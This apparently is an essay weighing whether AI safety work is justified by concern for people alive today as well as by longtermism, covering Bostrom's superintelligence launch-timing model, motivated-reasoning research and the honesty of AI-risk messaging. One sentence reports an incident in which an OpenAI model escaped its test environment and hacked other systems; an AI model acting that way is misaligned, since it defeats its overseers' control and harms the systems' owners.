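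Someone who takes consent seriously could oppose an early launch for the sake of living people alone, and so end up close to the longtermist answer. To pass the test, she would have to apply the same principle to delay, since people who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to wait. One commenter on the paper held that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who then die, while another thought that failing to rescue people is different from harming them. If the second commenter is right, a launch is harder to justify than a delay that leads to as many deaths.

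People also care about each other. Bostrom accepts that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. No opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which he acknowledges he left for a separate analysis. One critic described a world in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. If only living people's well-being counts, this is hardly a loss, yet the critic was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave the future ones with debts. Both could be right if people care about humanity's future, but much less than they care about themselves.

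Even a modest concern for later generations would change the timing a great deal. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all those generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, this would lengthen the acceptable delay from eight months to nearly 11 years and reduce the risk at launch from almost 19% to about 6%.

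The present-person view can count the desire for humanity to survive, because the people who have that desire are alive now. Counting it brings the view closer to longtermism, but it also weakens the claim that AI safety needs no appeal to the future. An advocate who relies on this desire is asking her listeners to care about future generations indirectly, because people alive now care about them.

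Bostrom's model contains another choice on which the two views differ. He notes that the risk figure can also stand for the share of people expected to die. In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is therefore exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity. A longtermist would much prefer the second outcome, for the same reason as in Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars.

Bostrom originally meant to analyse the timing from the standpoint of future generations too, but left that out because the paper was already long. He says he would not endorse the present-person view all things considered, and treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament". He also says that his results do not support any particular policy on their own, because nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or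 become a permanent ban. Häggström calls the restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers might act on. The change of emphasis from Bostrom's earlier work has also made some readers suspicious. But the restriction makes the paper useful here, because Bostrom follows the present-person view to a conclusion that most longtermists would reject, and does not claim that the two views agree.

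### Refuges and the problem of overshooting

Shulman and Thornley's "pure longtermist goods" provide a second test. Suppose that a refuge for 10,000 people costs $1 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being needed. On average it saves ten people alive now, at $100 million each, whereas bednets save a life for $5,500. If the residents would have an even chance of rebuilding civilisation, the refuge also preserves an average of 50 billion of the 100 trillion future lives in Newberry's smallest scenario, at about two cents each. No plausible change in the price of bednets would make the two views agree on which to fund.

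Shulman and Thornley accept this difference and don't argue that refuges are worth their cost to people alive today. They suggest instead that governments should count what citizens would willingly pay to uphold their moral commitments, as American regulators have sometimes done. Longtermists would have to persuade people to want this, but if each American would give $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

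The two views should also differ on nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that such a war destroys humanity's potential at only about 0.1%. Spending to prevent one is therefore a better way to help people alive now than to help later generations. With a fixed budget, a strongly longtermist government would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics, even to projects that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject.

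Shulman and Thornley's broader complaint is that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots". It is meant to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes, but it seems to justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation. A government that added up the lives in Newberry's smallest scenario could accept the deaths of ten million citizens to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. They conclude that no democracy could keep such a policy for long, and that longtermists shouldn't ask for it.

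Ord disagrees. Many people think it would be especially terrible for their generation to be the one that ended humanity, but this does not commit them to unlimited sacrifice. Neither does believing that people matter equally whenever they live. Most of us think that people matter equally wherever they are born, and still think there are limits to what a government may take from its citizens to help foreigners. Ord's proposals are modest. He would raise spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% of world output in the longer term.

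Shulman and Thornley reply that they were criticising only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They agree that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but say these are little help to governments deciding how much risk a project must remove per $1 billion to deserve funding. This is a difficulty for Ord. Limits on sacrifice make longtermism more humane and closer to the present-person view, but until someone specifies those limits, nobody can work out whether the two views agree about a particular budget.

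Shulman and Thornley still maintain that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. One reason they give is that safety measures make each other less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

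That reasoning works fairly well for spending, but it is less convincing for the timing of superintelligence. In the table, the planner who counts only living people launches when the risk is nearly 19%, while Binder's planner launches when it is below 1%. The more demanding policy, a delay of decades, removes most of the danger. Shulman and Thornley recognise that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures for their diseases. But they don't include this conflict among the main differences between the two policies, although it is the largest on Bostrom's assumptions.

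### Which measures pass

Research that makes AI systems safer without delaying them is good on both views. Whether it does more for people alive today than bednets depends on how much risk it removes. Safety tests are also good on both views, provided that companies act on the results. When Bostrom adds tests to his model, people alive today do better on average, because companies can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. A short pause once a dangerous system exists is usually good on both views too, as long as researchers are making quick progress on safety.

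A pause of several decades is usually too long on the present-person view. In Bostrom's basic model, a wait that long is best for living people only if the risk is very high and safety work is slow but still makes progress. At a 50% risk, if research removes only 1% of it a year, an immediate launch is better for them. Discounting, or a smaller gain in lifespan, can justify a longer pause when the risk is high. General measures to slow AI years before anyone can build superintelligence also tend to be bad for living people, since Bostrom's planner would sometimes prefer to speed up development in those years. Alexander thought differences between longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely affect practice, but they could affect a decision about a pause, which governments may well have to make. MacAskill warned in 2022 that people persuaded to care about AI for the sake of the living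 might become accelerationists.

The present-person view does not justify building refuges, or spending more on safety once the same money would save more living people if spent on bednets. The views also differ on value lock-in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses an agreement to delay sending probes beyond the Solar System until people have decided how to govern space. Such an agreement could matter enormously to later generations but hardly at all to anyone alive now.

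The two views can disagree even about safety research once other people react to it. Binder points out that a government or company mainly concerned with its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. If a government thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and AI risk is falling by a tenth a year, it should be willing to launch once the risk reaches about 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until it reaches about 1%. Publishing a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore prompt that government to launch at once, before a more careful developer could build something safer. People alive now might reasonably welcome the earlier launch, but a longtermist would have reason to share the technique only with developers she trusted to wait.

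## Looking for motivated reasoning in how the belief arose

A person can answer hard cases consistently even if she chose her conclusion before her reasons. To find out whether she did, one has to look at what she believed first and how she responded to new arguments. Psychologists have studied motivated reasoning for decades, mostly in politics and law, and their experiments give some idea of what it looks like and how strong it is.

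### Beliefs that fall into line

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons tests thought that testing seriously endangered people's health, did little to improve weapons and worsened international tension. Their opponents usually disagreed on all three points. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1976 that the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value, so there was no reason to expect people's opinions on the two to be correlated. Baron's *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009) takes both the example and the name "belief overkill" from Jervis.

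The case for AI safety also depends on separate estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone, how much research can reduce that risk, and how much good AI would otherwise do for people alive now. Someone who wants safety to come first can argue for it more easily if the danger is great, the research works and cures from AI are a long way off. But a very dangerous technology is probably hard to make safe, and AI powerful enough to kill everyone could presumably do a lot for medicine. If all three of her estimates favour the same policy, that is a reason to ask how she reached each one.

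Baron tried to produce the pattern in an experiment shortly after the 2004 American election. He asked 171 people online to compare pairs of invented candidates. In each pair, one candidate was conservative on a moral issue such as abortion and liberal on a practical one such as taxes, and the other was the reverse. A candidate's moral position slightly affected how people rated the practical one, although a candidate's view on abortion should not change what people think of a tax rise. For each extra point by which people favoured a candidate's moral position, on a five-point scale, their rating of the same candidate's practical position rose by about 0.09 points. The effect of practical positions on ratings of moral ones was only 0.01 points and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

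Participants varied widely in how often they reported a conflict between the two issues, even though every pair of candidates clashed along party lines. A quarter of them reported a conflict in 7% of cases or fewer, and another quarter reported one in 56% or more. Some people evidently find it easy to say that a candidate they like is wrong about an issue such as taxes.

The shifts can be much larger when people have to reach a verdict. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants decided a libel case with six disputed points. When they judged similar points separately beforehand, their opinions were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.06. After they decided the case, the average was 0.42. People in such experiments also end up very confident of their verdict, whichever it is.

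Simon and Read think that this process is usually helpful. It lets us read a smudged word, for instance, by settling on the letters that make sense together. They also think it is mostly automatic, so an honest person who searches her own mind for bias may not find any. The process changes weakly held beliefs most, and the weakest belief in the present-person case for AI safety is about how much risk the next $1 billion would remove. Published estimates of this differ by a factor of a thousand. Someone who would otherwise guess 0.0015 percentage points has to raise her guess by only about half to put AI safety ahead of bednets, and neither she nor anyone else would be likely to notice an adjustment that small.

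### When moral beliefs change factual ones

*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) argues that people often escape a moral conflict by adjusting what they believe about the facts. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto) describes one of the earlier studies, which asked more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. They rated whether each policy was wrong in itself, whatever its results, and then answered questions about its costs and benefits. The more wrong people thought a policy was in itself, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. The link was stronger among people with firmer moral convictions, and among those who said they knew more about the issue.

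This correlation alone doesn't show which belief came first. Someone may oppose the death penalty because she thinks it fails to deter murderers. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* raises the same problem about a puzzle in which you can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. A person who refuses may have a principle against killing, or may just doubt that the man would stop the trolley.

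Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment was right in itself or that it was wrong in itself. The essays changed readers' factual beliefs as well as their moral views, even though neither essay mentioned deterrence or wrongful convictions. Readers of the essay against capital punishment came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people.

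An essay on the moral importance of future generations also contains no information about whether AI safety research works. A reader who finds it convincing has good reason to care more about extinction, but no reason to raise her estimate of how much a $10 million grant would reduce the risk. Anyone who recorded her estimates before becoming a longtermist could check whether they had changed, and what evidence had changed them.

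Not everyone would regard such a change as a mistake. Three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* suggest that people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. A person who thinks it irresponsible to doubt the danger from AI could easily come to treat her own confidence as a duty. Social reinforcement can make this worse. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, use it to help explain why American liberals and conservatives disagree about facts, and it is also common in a small movement whose members read the same few websites.

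### Choosing a principle to suit the case

People may also adjust the moral standard itself. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) gave 88 Californian students a version of the trolley puzzle in which someone throws a man onto the tracks to save 100 musicians. Half read about Tyrone Payton and the New York Philharmonic, and the other half about Chip Ellsworth III and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberals were more willing to accept the killing, and the general principle behind it, when the victim's name suggested he was white. More conservative students showed no such difference. A study of 176 people, in which the victim was an injured man on an overcrowded lifeboat, had the same result.

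In a third scenario, with 144 students, the conservatives were the inconsistent ones. They were more willing to accept accidental civilian deaths in Iraq when an American attack killed Iraqis than when an Iraqi attack killed Americans.

Hardly any of the participants would have defended this. In a preliminary survey of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race was irrelevant. Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, and their two answers correlated at 0.98. But liberals' answers to both versions depended on which victim they had read about first. They seem to have chosen a principle to suit the first case and then applied it to the second. An advocate could do the same with AI, so consistent answers about pauses and refuges are only limited evidence that she started from her principles.

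These experiments are suggestive but not strong evidence, because the samples are fairly small and most of the important results only just reach statistical significance. In one further study, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic or multicultural words. The patriotic words made students more willing to accept Iraqi deaths, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing some of this technique's best-known results. Monroe and Ysidron (2021), in *Not so motivated after all?*, also challenged a related finding, that seeing people behave immorally strengthens belief in free will, after three attempts to replicate it. It is reasonable to conclude that people sometimes reason backwards from a favoured answer, but the experiments can't show how often AI safety advocates do.

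### What to look for

Lewis suggested several signs of bias that an outsider can check without running an experiment. One is that a new moral belief doesn't change what a person does. If Eleanor comes to care about the far future, her donations or career plans should probably change, and she should be suspicious of herself if only her list of reasons grows. One commenter on Lewis's essay did change his plans after noticing that his crowdfunding project was trying both to raise money for good causes and to do research. He gave the project lower priority so that he could concentrate on one aim.

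80,000 Hours does well on this test, since it changed its top cause several times in response to new arguments. But this shows only that it takes longtermism seriously. To test the claim that the two views agree, we would have to look at people who move the other way, such as AI safety workers who lose faith in longtermism.

Some of them could reasonably stay in the field, but one would expect them to change projects. Lewis noticed that people who defended animal charities for their effects on the far future usually recommended the same animal charities as before. If they had been choosing for the far future, they would have looked for the charities that did most to change how later generations treat animals. Similarly, someone who now works on AI only for the sake of living people should lose interest in how later generations will govern space and become more interested in preventing lethal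 disasters in the next twenty years. If she still favours exactly the same projects, she probably isn't choosing them on the basis of the present-person view.

Another sign is that people stop looking for reasons once their old answer seems secure. Lewis saw this in the poverty campaigners, and an AI safety advocate does much the same if she says only that AI could kill everyone now alive. She has given a reason to look into AI safety, but she hasn't estimated what a project would achieve or compared it with bednets. Lewis and Lifland both made that comparison, and Lifland kept questioning his figures even though they put AI safety first.

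It is also a bad sign if nearly everyone who reports agreement was already committed to the cause. Lewis proposed comparing people who met the same two ideas in different orders. If opera lovers who later take up human welfare often say that opera is best for both, but people who cared about welfare first hardly ever do, at least one group is biased.

A survey that asked only about people's present moral views and favourite causes could not show whether they went from longtermism to AI safety or from AI safety to longtermism. It would also have to ask when they adopted each belief. Comparing their answers with old posts and donations would help, because people may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. The most informative group would be people who know a lot about AI but have never accepted longtermism. If they ranked AI safety first about as often as longtermists do, it would be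 hard to attribute the agreement to longtermism.

Lewis also looked at whether people move towards a view as they learn more. In 2016 he had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to far-future causes than moved back, and that far-future supporters were generally better informed. This might mean that far-future causes had better arguments, but Lewis noted that most people also heard about global poverty first, so there were many more of them to convert. Suppose that 1,000 people support poverty charities and 50 support AI safety, and that a tenth of each group changes sides after hearing the other's case. A hundred people then move to AI safety and only five leave it, although the two cases are equally persuasive. To compare the arguments, we would need to know what share of each group changes its mind after hearing the other side.

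A commenter added a simpler test, whether the speaker finds the coincidence remarkable. Someone with good evidence that opera is best for human welfare should first admit that nobody would expect this. Another commenter gave the example of the economist David Friedman, who noticed that philosophers asking which rights are just and economists asking which legal rules are efficient arrive at roughly the same rules, and that these resemble existing law. He called this puzzling and set out to explain it.

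Lifland, who was suspicious of the agreement from the start, passes this test too. But an advocate who isn't surprised may have an explanation. Alexander, for example, pointed to how soon most longtermists expected AI to transform the world, which is a checkable reason to expect some agreement. It would be more worrying if an advocate seemed neither surprised nor able to say why the two views should agree.

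### Which came first

In 80,000 Hours' own account of its priorities, concern for future generations came before AI, and Ord says the future is what really motivates him. If they now add that AI safety is also best for people alive today, they are in roughly the same position as Lewis's poverty campaigners, who had their cause before their new argument for it.

But there is an innocent explanation for why longtermism came first. Longtermists had a strong reason to search for threats to human survival when few other people were interested. If one of the threats they found was also likely to kill people now alive, the agreement between the two views would be real. The important test is whether people with no commitment to longtermism also conclude that the threat to people now alive is serious.

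Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, seems to rely less on arguments about future generations. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, he writes that he is convinced of the importance of AI risk mostly because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected. He thinks it would deserve attention even on "much more modest estimates" of how many people it might affect. If such risks were very small, he would be less sure that anyone should work on them.

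Most of the essay is an imagined argument between a utilitarian Karnofsky and a non-utilitarian one. The utilitarian shows that it is hard to hold that adding happy people is neutral. For example, every new life has some chance of being miserable, so if miserable lives are bad and happy ones count for nothing, it would be better if nobody else were born, and extinction would be good. The non-utilitarian can't find the mistake but feels "tricked/talked into" the conclusion and refuses to accept it. Karnofsky sympathises with both. If these arguments were the only ones for reducing existential risk, he would spend a substantial part of $1 billion on it, but probably less than half.

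This counts against bias in his case, because he separates his moral doubts from his estimate of the danger and identifies a belief about the world that would change his mind. But he doesn't say that AI safety would come first if only living people counted. A "modest" estimate could still include several future generations, since one of the figures he considers is the 80 billion people who will live over the next ten generations. He also describes the reasons he had when he wrote the essay, which may not be the ones that first drew him to the subject.

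People who joined the field more recently may have a different history. Someone who first read about AI risk in a newspaper could have taken it up out of fear for her own children and heard of longtermism only later. If she then says that AI safety is also best for the far future, that is the claim to check for bias. She would have to show that her favourite projects do more for later generations than, for example, work on how AI might lock in bad values.

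### The same check on people who want AI sooner

After Bostrom published his paper on when to launch superintelligence, a reader on LessWrong asked why he now emphasised the interests of people alive today. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

Lewis's signs of motivated reasoning give little reason to suspect Bostrom. Oliver gets his old answer when he applies a new moral standard, but Bostrom got a very different answer when he applied one. He had already limited his claim to one moral perspective in 2014, as he does in the new paper.

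But the experiments by Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that one of his readers who already wants AI soon might adopt the present-person view because it supports what she wants. One way to check is to see whether she accepts the view on other subjects, such as the choice between deworming pills and climate policy. If she counts only living people on AI but appeals to future generations on the climate or the national debt, she has probably chosen the principle to fit the case. The same goes for a safety advocate who uses the present-person view only when talking to people who reject longtermism.

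Barnett, who wants AI sooner, is in effect saying that neither view gives a good reason for delay. This is a weaker claim than saying that acceleration is the best policy on both views, which would be just as surprising as saying that a long pause is best on both. A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed another example, the idea that building enormous language models is good for AI capabilities and also the best thing for safety. People paid to build such models have an obvious motive to believe this.

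There is good evidence that a general attitude to a technology can distort judgements in either direction. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, asked 1,552 people in the United States and Britain to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Participants then read a passage about only the risks or only the benefits, and rated both again. Those who read that the risks were high lowered their rating of the benefits, and those who read that the benefits were high lowered their rating of the risks. But reading that the benefits were low did not make people think the risks were higher. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect comes from feelings, as an earlier theory proposed, or from something else.

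Better information about AI should often move ratings of its benefits and risks in the same direction, since a more capable system could both cure more diseases and do more damage. So it is suspicious if someone reads about a dangerous new ability and concludes that AI will do less for medicine, or is impressed by a new drug and concludes that AI is safer. Bostrom's model at least avoids this mistake, because it allows for very long lives and very high risks together.

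### What a biased history can't show

Suppose Eleanor has traced Oliver's whole history and is sure that he loved opera long before he cared about human welfare. He could still be right, and rejecting his claim merely because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy. But ignoring its origin would also be unwise. Lewis gives the example of someone who is unsure whether God exists and hears the case from a friendly Christian apologist. The arguments may be good, but the apologist has probably selected them, so the listener should be less persuaded than she would be by a neutral speaker.

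How much a listener should discount a case for AI safety depends on how much of it they have to take on trust. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the break-even risk reduction, whatever the motives of the person who did it. But when an advocate says that a particular project will achieve that reduction, the listener has to rely on the advocate's judgement, so a history of bias matters a good deal.

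Oliver might reply that people who work in opera rate it so highly because they know more about it. AI safety researchers can say the same with some justification, since they know which methods have been tried and how well they work. To tell expertise from bias, Lewis suggests checking whether insiders' views on related questions predict where general opinion will move. People who worried about AI in 2016 can point out that hundreds of AI scientists have since called the risk of extinction a global priority. This is some evidence that they saw a real danger early, but much weaker evidence about what another $1 billion of research would achieve, because the scientists did not address that question.

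Some people who seem biased are only doing a job. A commenter who ran Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, said she was deeply uncertain which cause was best. Because of her position, people assumed she favoured global poverty and kept asking her to defend it. The organisers of one conference wanted her to argue for work on global poverty on a panel, opposite advocates for animals and for existential risk. She ended up arguing for building the movement instead, and argued against it in a separate talk. Anyone who heard only one of these speeches would have misunderstood her views. But she also thought that people who always defend the same cause can easily become more convinced of it than of the others.

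## Judging agreement that is offered in order to persuade

An advocate who knows why she favours AI safety may still give her listeners a different reason. Suppose Nora works on AI safety because she wants humanity to have a long future. She is speaking to parents who have never thought about the distant future, so she tells them that AI could kill their children. She picked this argument to suit her audience, as lawyers and fundraisers do, and not because of unconscious bias. We can't tell from her motive alone whether she has misled anyone.

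### When the stated reason is enough

Nora is being honest if what she says is true and would justify her request on its own. Whether it would depends on the request. If she wants the parents to support a law requiring companies to test powerful models, she only has to show that the law is worth its cost to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case may well show that. If she wants $1,000 that the parents would otherwise spend on bednets, she has to show that her project would save more living people than the nets. That is much harder, since estimates of what safety work achieves differ by a factor of a thousand. If she wants them to pay for a refuge for 10,000 survivors, the danger to their children is hardly a reason to do so, because almost none of those children would get a place.

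A practical check is to imagine Nora telling the parents that she mostly cares about future generations. If they would still support the testing law, her silence did them no harm, but if they would want their money back, she was hiding something that mattered to them. She should also answer honestly if somebody asks.

Some people hold advocates to a stricter standard. Barnes (2023) wrote in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that it is probably bad to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and don't say so. He doubted that work on global catastrophes is the best way to help people alive today. If he is right, people who took up that work for this reason ought to move to global health or animal welfare, but he feared they wouldn't, because nobody would have taught them to compare causes.

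A technical AI safety researcher replied that she is not a longtermist but still thinks donations to AI safety do more good than donations to global health. She may be wrong, but she isn't hiding anything. A listener who hears only the present-person argument can't tell whether it comes from someone like her or someone like Nora.

Another participant complained about the warning that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The commenter estimated that effective altruists usually stop calling a disaster existential if more than about 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people today, survives. An advocate who would neglect a disaster that killed 99.9% of people is not acting on the reason she gives her listeners, which is that they might die. Her listeners would want her to work on preventing that disaster too.

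### What Alexander and MacAskill recommended

By 2022 effective altruists were putting "longtermism" in the names of their funds, and MacAskill was about to publish a book on it. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander complained that discussions of AI often began by asking whether your descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as you do. He thought this was a poor way to get people worried about something that might kill them within decades. Simply warning them of that danger, he argued, gives them a strong reason to care at once, and nobody can accuse the speaker of neglecting people who are suffering now. It also focuses objections on whether the risk is really high, which he considered the most important thing to argue about. He made an exception for philosophers, writing that if longtermism motivates them, "they should say so".

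Neel Nanda, who had recently given the same advice in a post, added that very few people accept the arguments about AI risk and then decline to work on it because they don't care about future people. But one commenter pointed out that the short warning depends on a higher estimate of the risk. A longtermist can treat AI as a top priority even if the risk over the next thirty years is one in a thousand, while the warning about your own death needs a risk of perhaps 1% or more. The commenter found the arguments for such high figures "brittle". Another commenter thought the most honest approach was to be open about both the ethics and the forecast. Nora could do this by adding one sentence, and it is hard to see what she would lose by it.

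MacAskill replied that even if the two views agree for now, this is "a very fragile state of affairs", and he didn't want to rely on it. He preferred to promote the end, protecting future generations, because the best means to it can change. He gave two examples of campaigns that had promoted a means. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may switch from beef to chicken. That fits the health advice but defeats the animal campaigner's aim, because it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. The campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s left environmentalists hating one of the best clean technologies available.

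He then described three ways in which recruiting people through fear of an early death could go wrong:

- Recruits would overlook other threats to the long-run future, such as the lock-in of poor values.
- Some would notice how much AI could do for them personally, decide that the risk was worth taking, and become accelerationists.
- If AI progress slowed over the next ten years and the danger seemed to recede, recruits would wander off instead of looking for the next-best way to help future generations, and whoever had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

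### The three predictions in 2026

Several recent works on AI by longtermist researchers deal with lock-in, and Hutchinson defends moving some effort from AI takeover to the danger of a permanent power grab. But these researchers already care about the far future, so their work doesn't test MacAskill's prediction. Public campaigns are a better test, and lock-in barely appears in them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on six themes, from jobs to weapons of mass destruction, and lock-in was not among them. The storyline recommended in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) includes people who use AI to gain control over others, but not how those people's values might affect later centuries.

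The accelerationist argument that MacAskill worried about has now been published, and Barnett and Bostrom both take it seriously. Ordinary voters seem less drawn to it. When Engagious, a focus group firm, played participants a script about the wonders AI would bring to health, longevity, food and the economy, they did not believe many of the claims. People who don't expect AI to extend their lives have little reason to gamble on it. But MacAskill was thinking of Silicon Valley, where many people do expect this.

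Events have not yet tested the third prediction, because AI progress has been very fast since 2022. But the focus groups give some reason to take it seriously. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not persuade conservative participants, but participants in a later round took catastrophe much more seriously after hearing about a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Concern that depends on incidents could fade after a few quiet years.

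### Which messages persuade people

In 2022 both sides had little evidence about what the public would respond to. MacAskill cited earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which people reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most popular messages was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". The other two were about unforeseen disasters and the odds that your grandchildren will face one, so a commenter reasonably inferred that talk of risk had done better. None of the messages was about AI. When people rated how much governments should prepare for about ten threats, AI came last.

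Rethink Priorities published fuller results in November 2024, in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated ideas connected with effective altruism. A third of them saw only a name, a third only a description, and a third both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and more people chose it as their least favourite idea than chose any other. People preferred the name "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential risk reduction", though the two had identical descriptions.

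In another study, about 1,200 British adults compared broad ideas with specific causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction did best, and longtermism again came last. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would prefer effective giving, the next least popular idea, to longtermism. In a third study, of about 1,400 Americans, people generally liked causes less when the description was more controversial. For AI, the more controversial description mentioned human extinction instead of research and regulation.

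Rethink Priorities calls these pilot studies and warns against reading too much into them. The description of longtermism was abstract and referred to effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", so a warmer description might have done better. But intuition can't replace such tests. Before the results came out, people bet on six of the comparisons in online prediction markets, and the markets got four wrong.

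People can like a cause without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them more likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last overall. This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people who hear it alone. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy message can also drag down a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

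In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them all to act. They nevertheless recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children, partly because they hope public pressure will lead to rules against the larger dangers. A mother might sign a petition because she is worried about how chatbots affect teenagers. If the petition asks for protections for teenagers, her reason fully supports it. If it asks for a limit on the computing power used to train new models, her reason supports it weakly or not at all, and the campaigners have used her signature for something else. To their credit, they published the strategy openly.

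Critics often say that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. There were signs in one experiment that people came to see those harms as less serious, but a larger one found no such effect. An advocate who believes in the extinction risk can therefore mention it without much fear of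 reducing concern about present harms.

The Engagious focus groups suggest that a message should begin with jobs, children and privacy, then describe a real incident, and only then raise catastrophe. This advice is useful, but the evidence for it is weak because the script changed in several ways between the two rounds and no control group heard the old one. Participants also supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is more relevant to the question of honesty. If that finding is right, a campaigner who leaves catastrophe out has not tricked them into supporting the policies.

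Polls can exaggerate this sort of support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. Between 59% and 78% supported government oversight of AI, depending on the framing, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The off-switch question asked people only to agree or disagree, which tends to produce high figures, and it did not mention any drawbacks.

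People who keep warning that AI might kill everyone, even though they know other messages work better, probably believe it. If they only wanted to be popular, they would talk about jobs instead.

### Changes of label

In November 2023, a year before Rethink Priorities published its results, Barnes noticed that several organisations had stopped using the word "longtermism". The funder Open Philanthropy renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building", where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Giving What We Can renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The Longtermism Fund, which it had run with the grantmaker Longview, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations, and said a change made for that reason alone "feels somewhat deceptive".

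The people involved gave other reasons. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team, wrote a memo in July 2022 and later published it as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023). In it, she asks her colleagues to imagine waking up without their memories and learning that AI might soon kill everyone. They would hardly decide that the best way to find help was to teach people a philosophy of the far future. She also thought the old approach was less honest, because it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up in one particular line of work. The memo's date supports her account, since she wrote it before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November and badly damaged effective altruism's reputation.

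Zabel accepts that the different motives could lead to different work. She can imagine that the welfare of digital minds will one day matter more than preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, and that the two aims will conflict. People who joined only to prevent a catastrophe would then be less useful to her. One reader applied the same worry to the past, suggesting that if effective altruists had settled on a simple message about effective charities in the early 2010s and stopped explaining their principles, they might have taken much longer to notice AI.

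A researcher at Giving What We Can told Barnes that the charity's new label was meant to cover both donors who want to protect future generations and donors who want to help people alive today. He added that the charity would be happy to include recommendations "that only make sense from a longtermist perspective". This is a problem for a donor who wants to help people alive today, because she could end up paying for a refuge. The label is accurate, but she also needs to know which recommendations depend on counting future people.

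Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund partly deals with this by requiring each recipient to have a public case for its work that appeals to "a wide range of donors". That should exclude most projects that only a longtermist would support. It also means we can't tell from the fund's grants how often the two views agree, because the fund picks projects they are likely to agree on.

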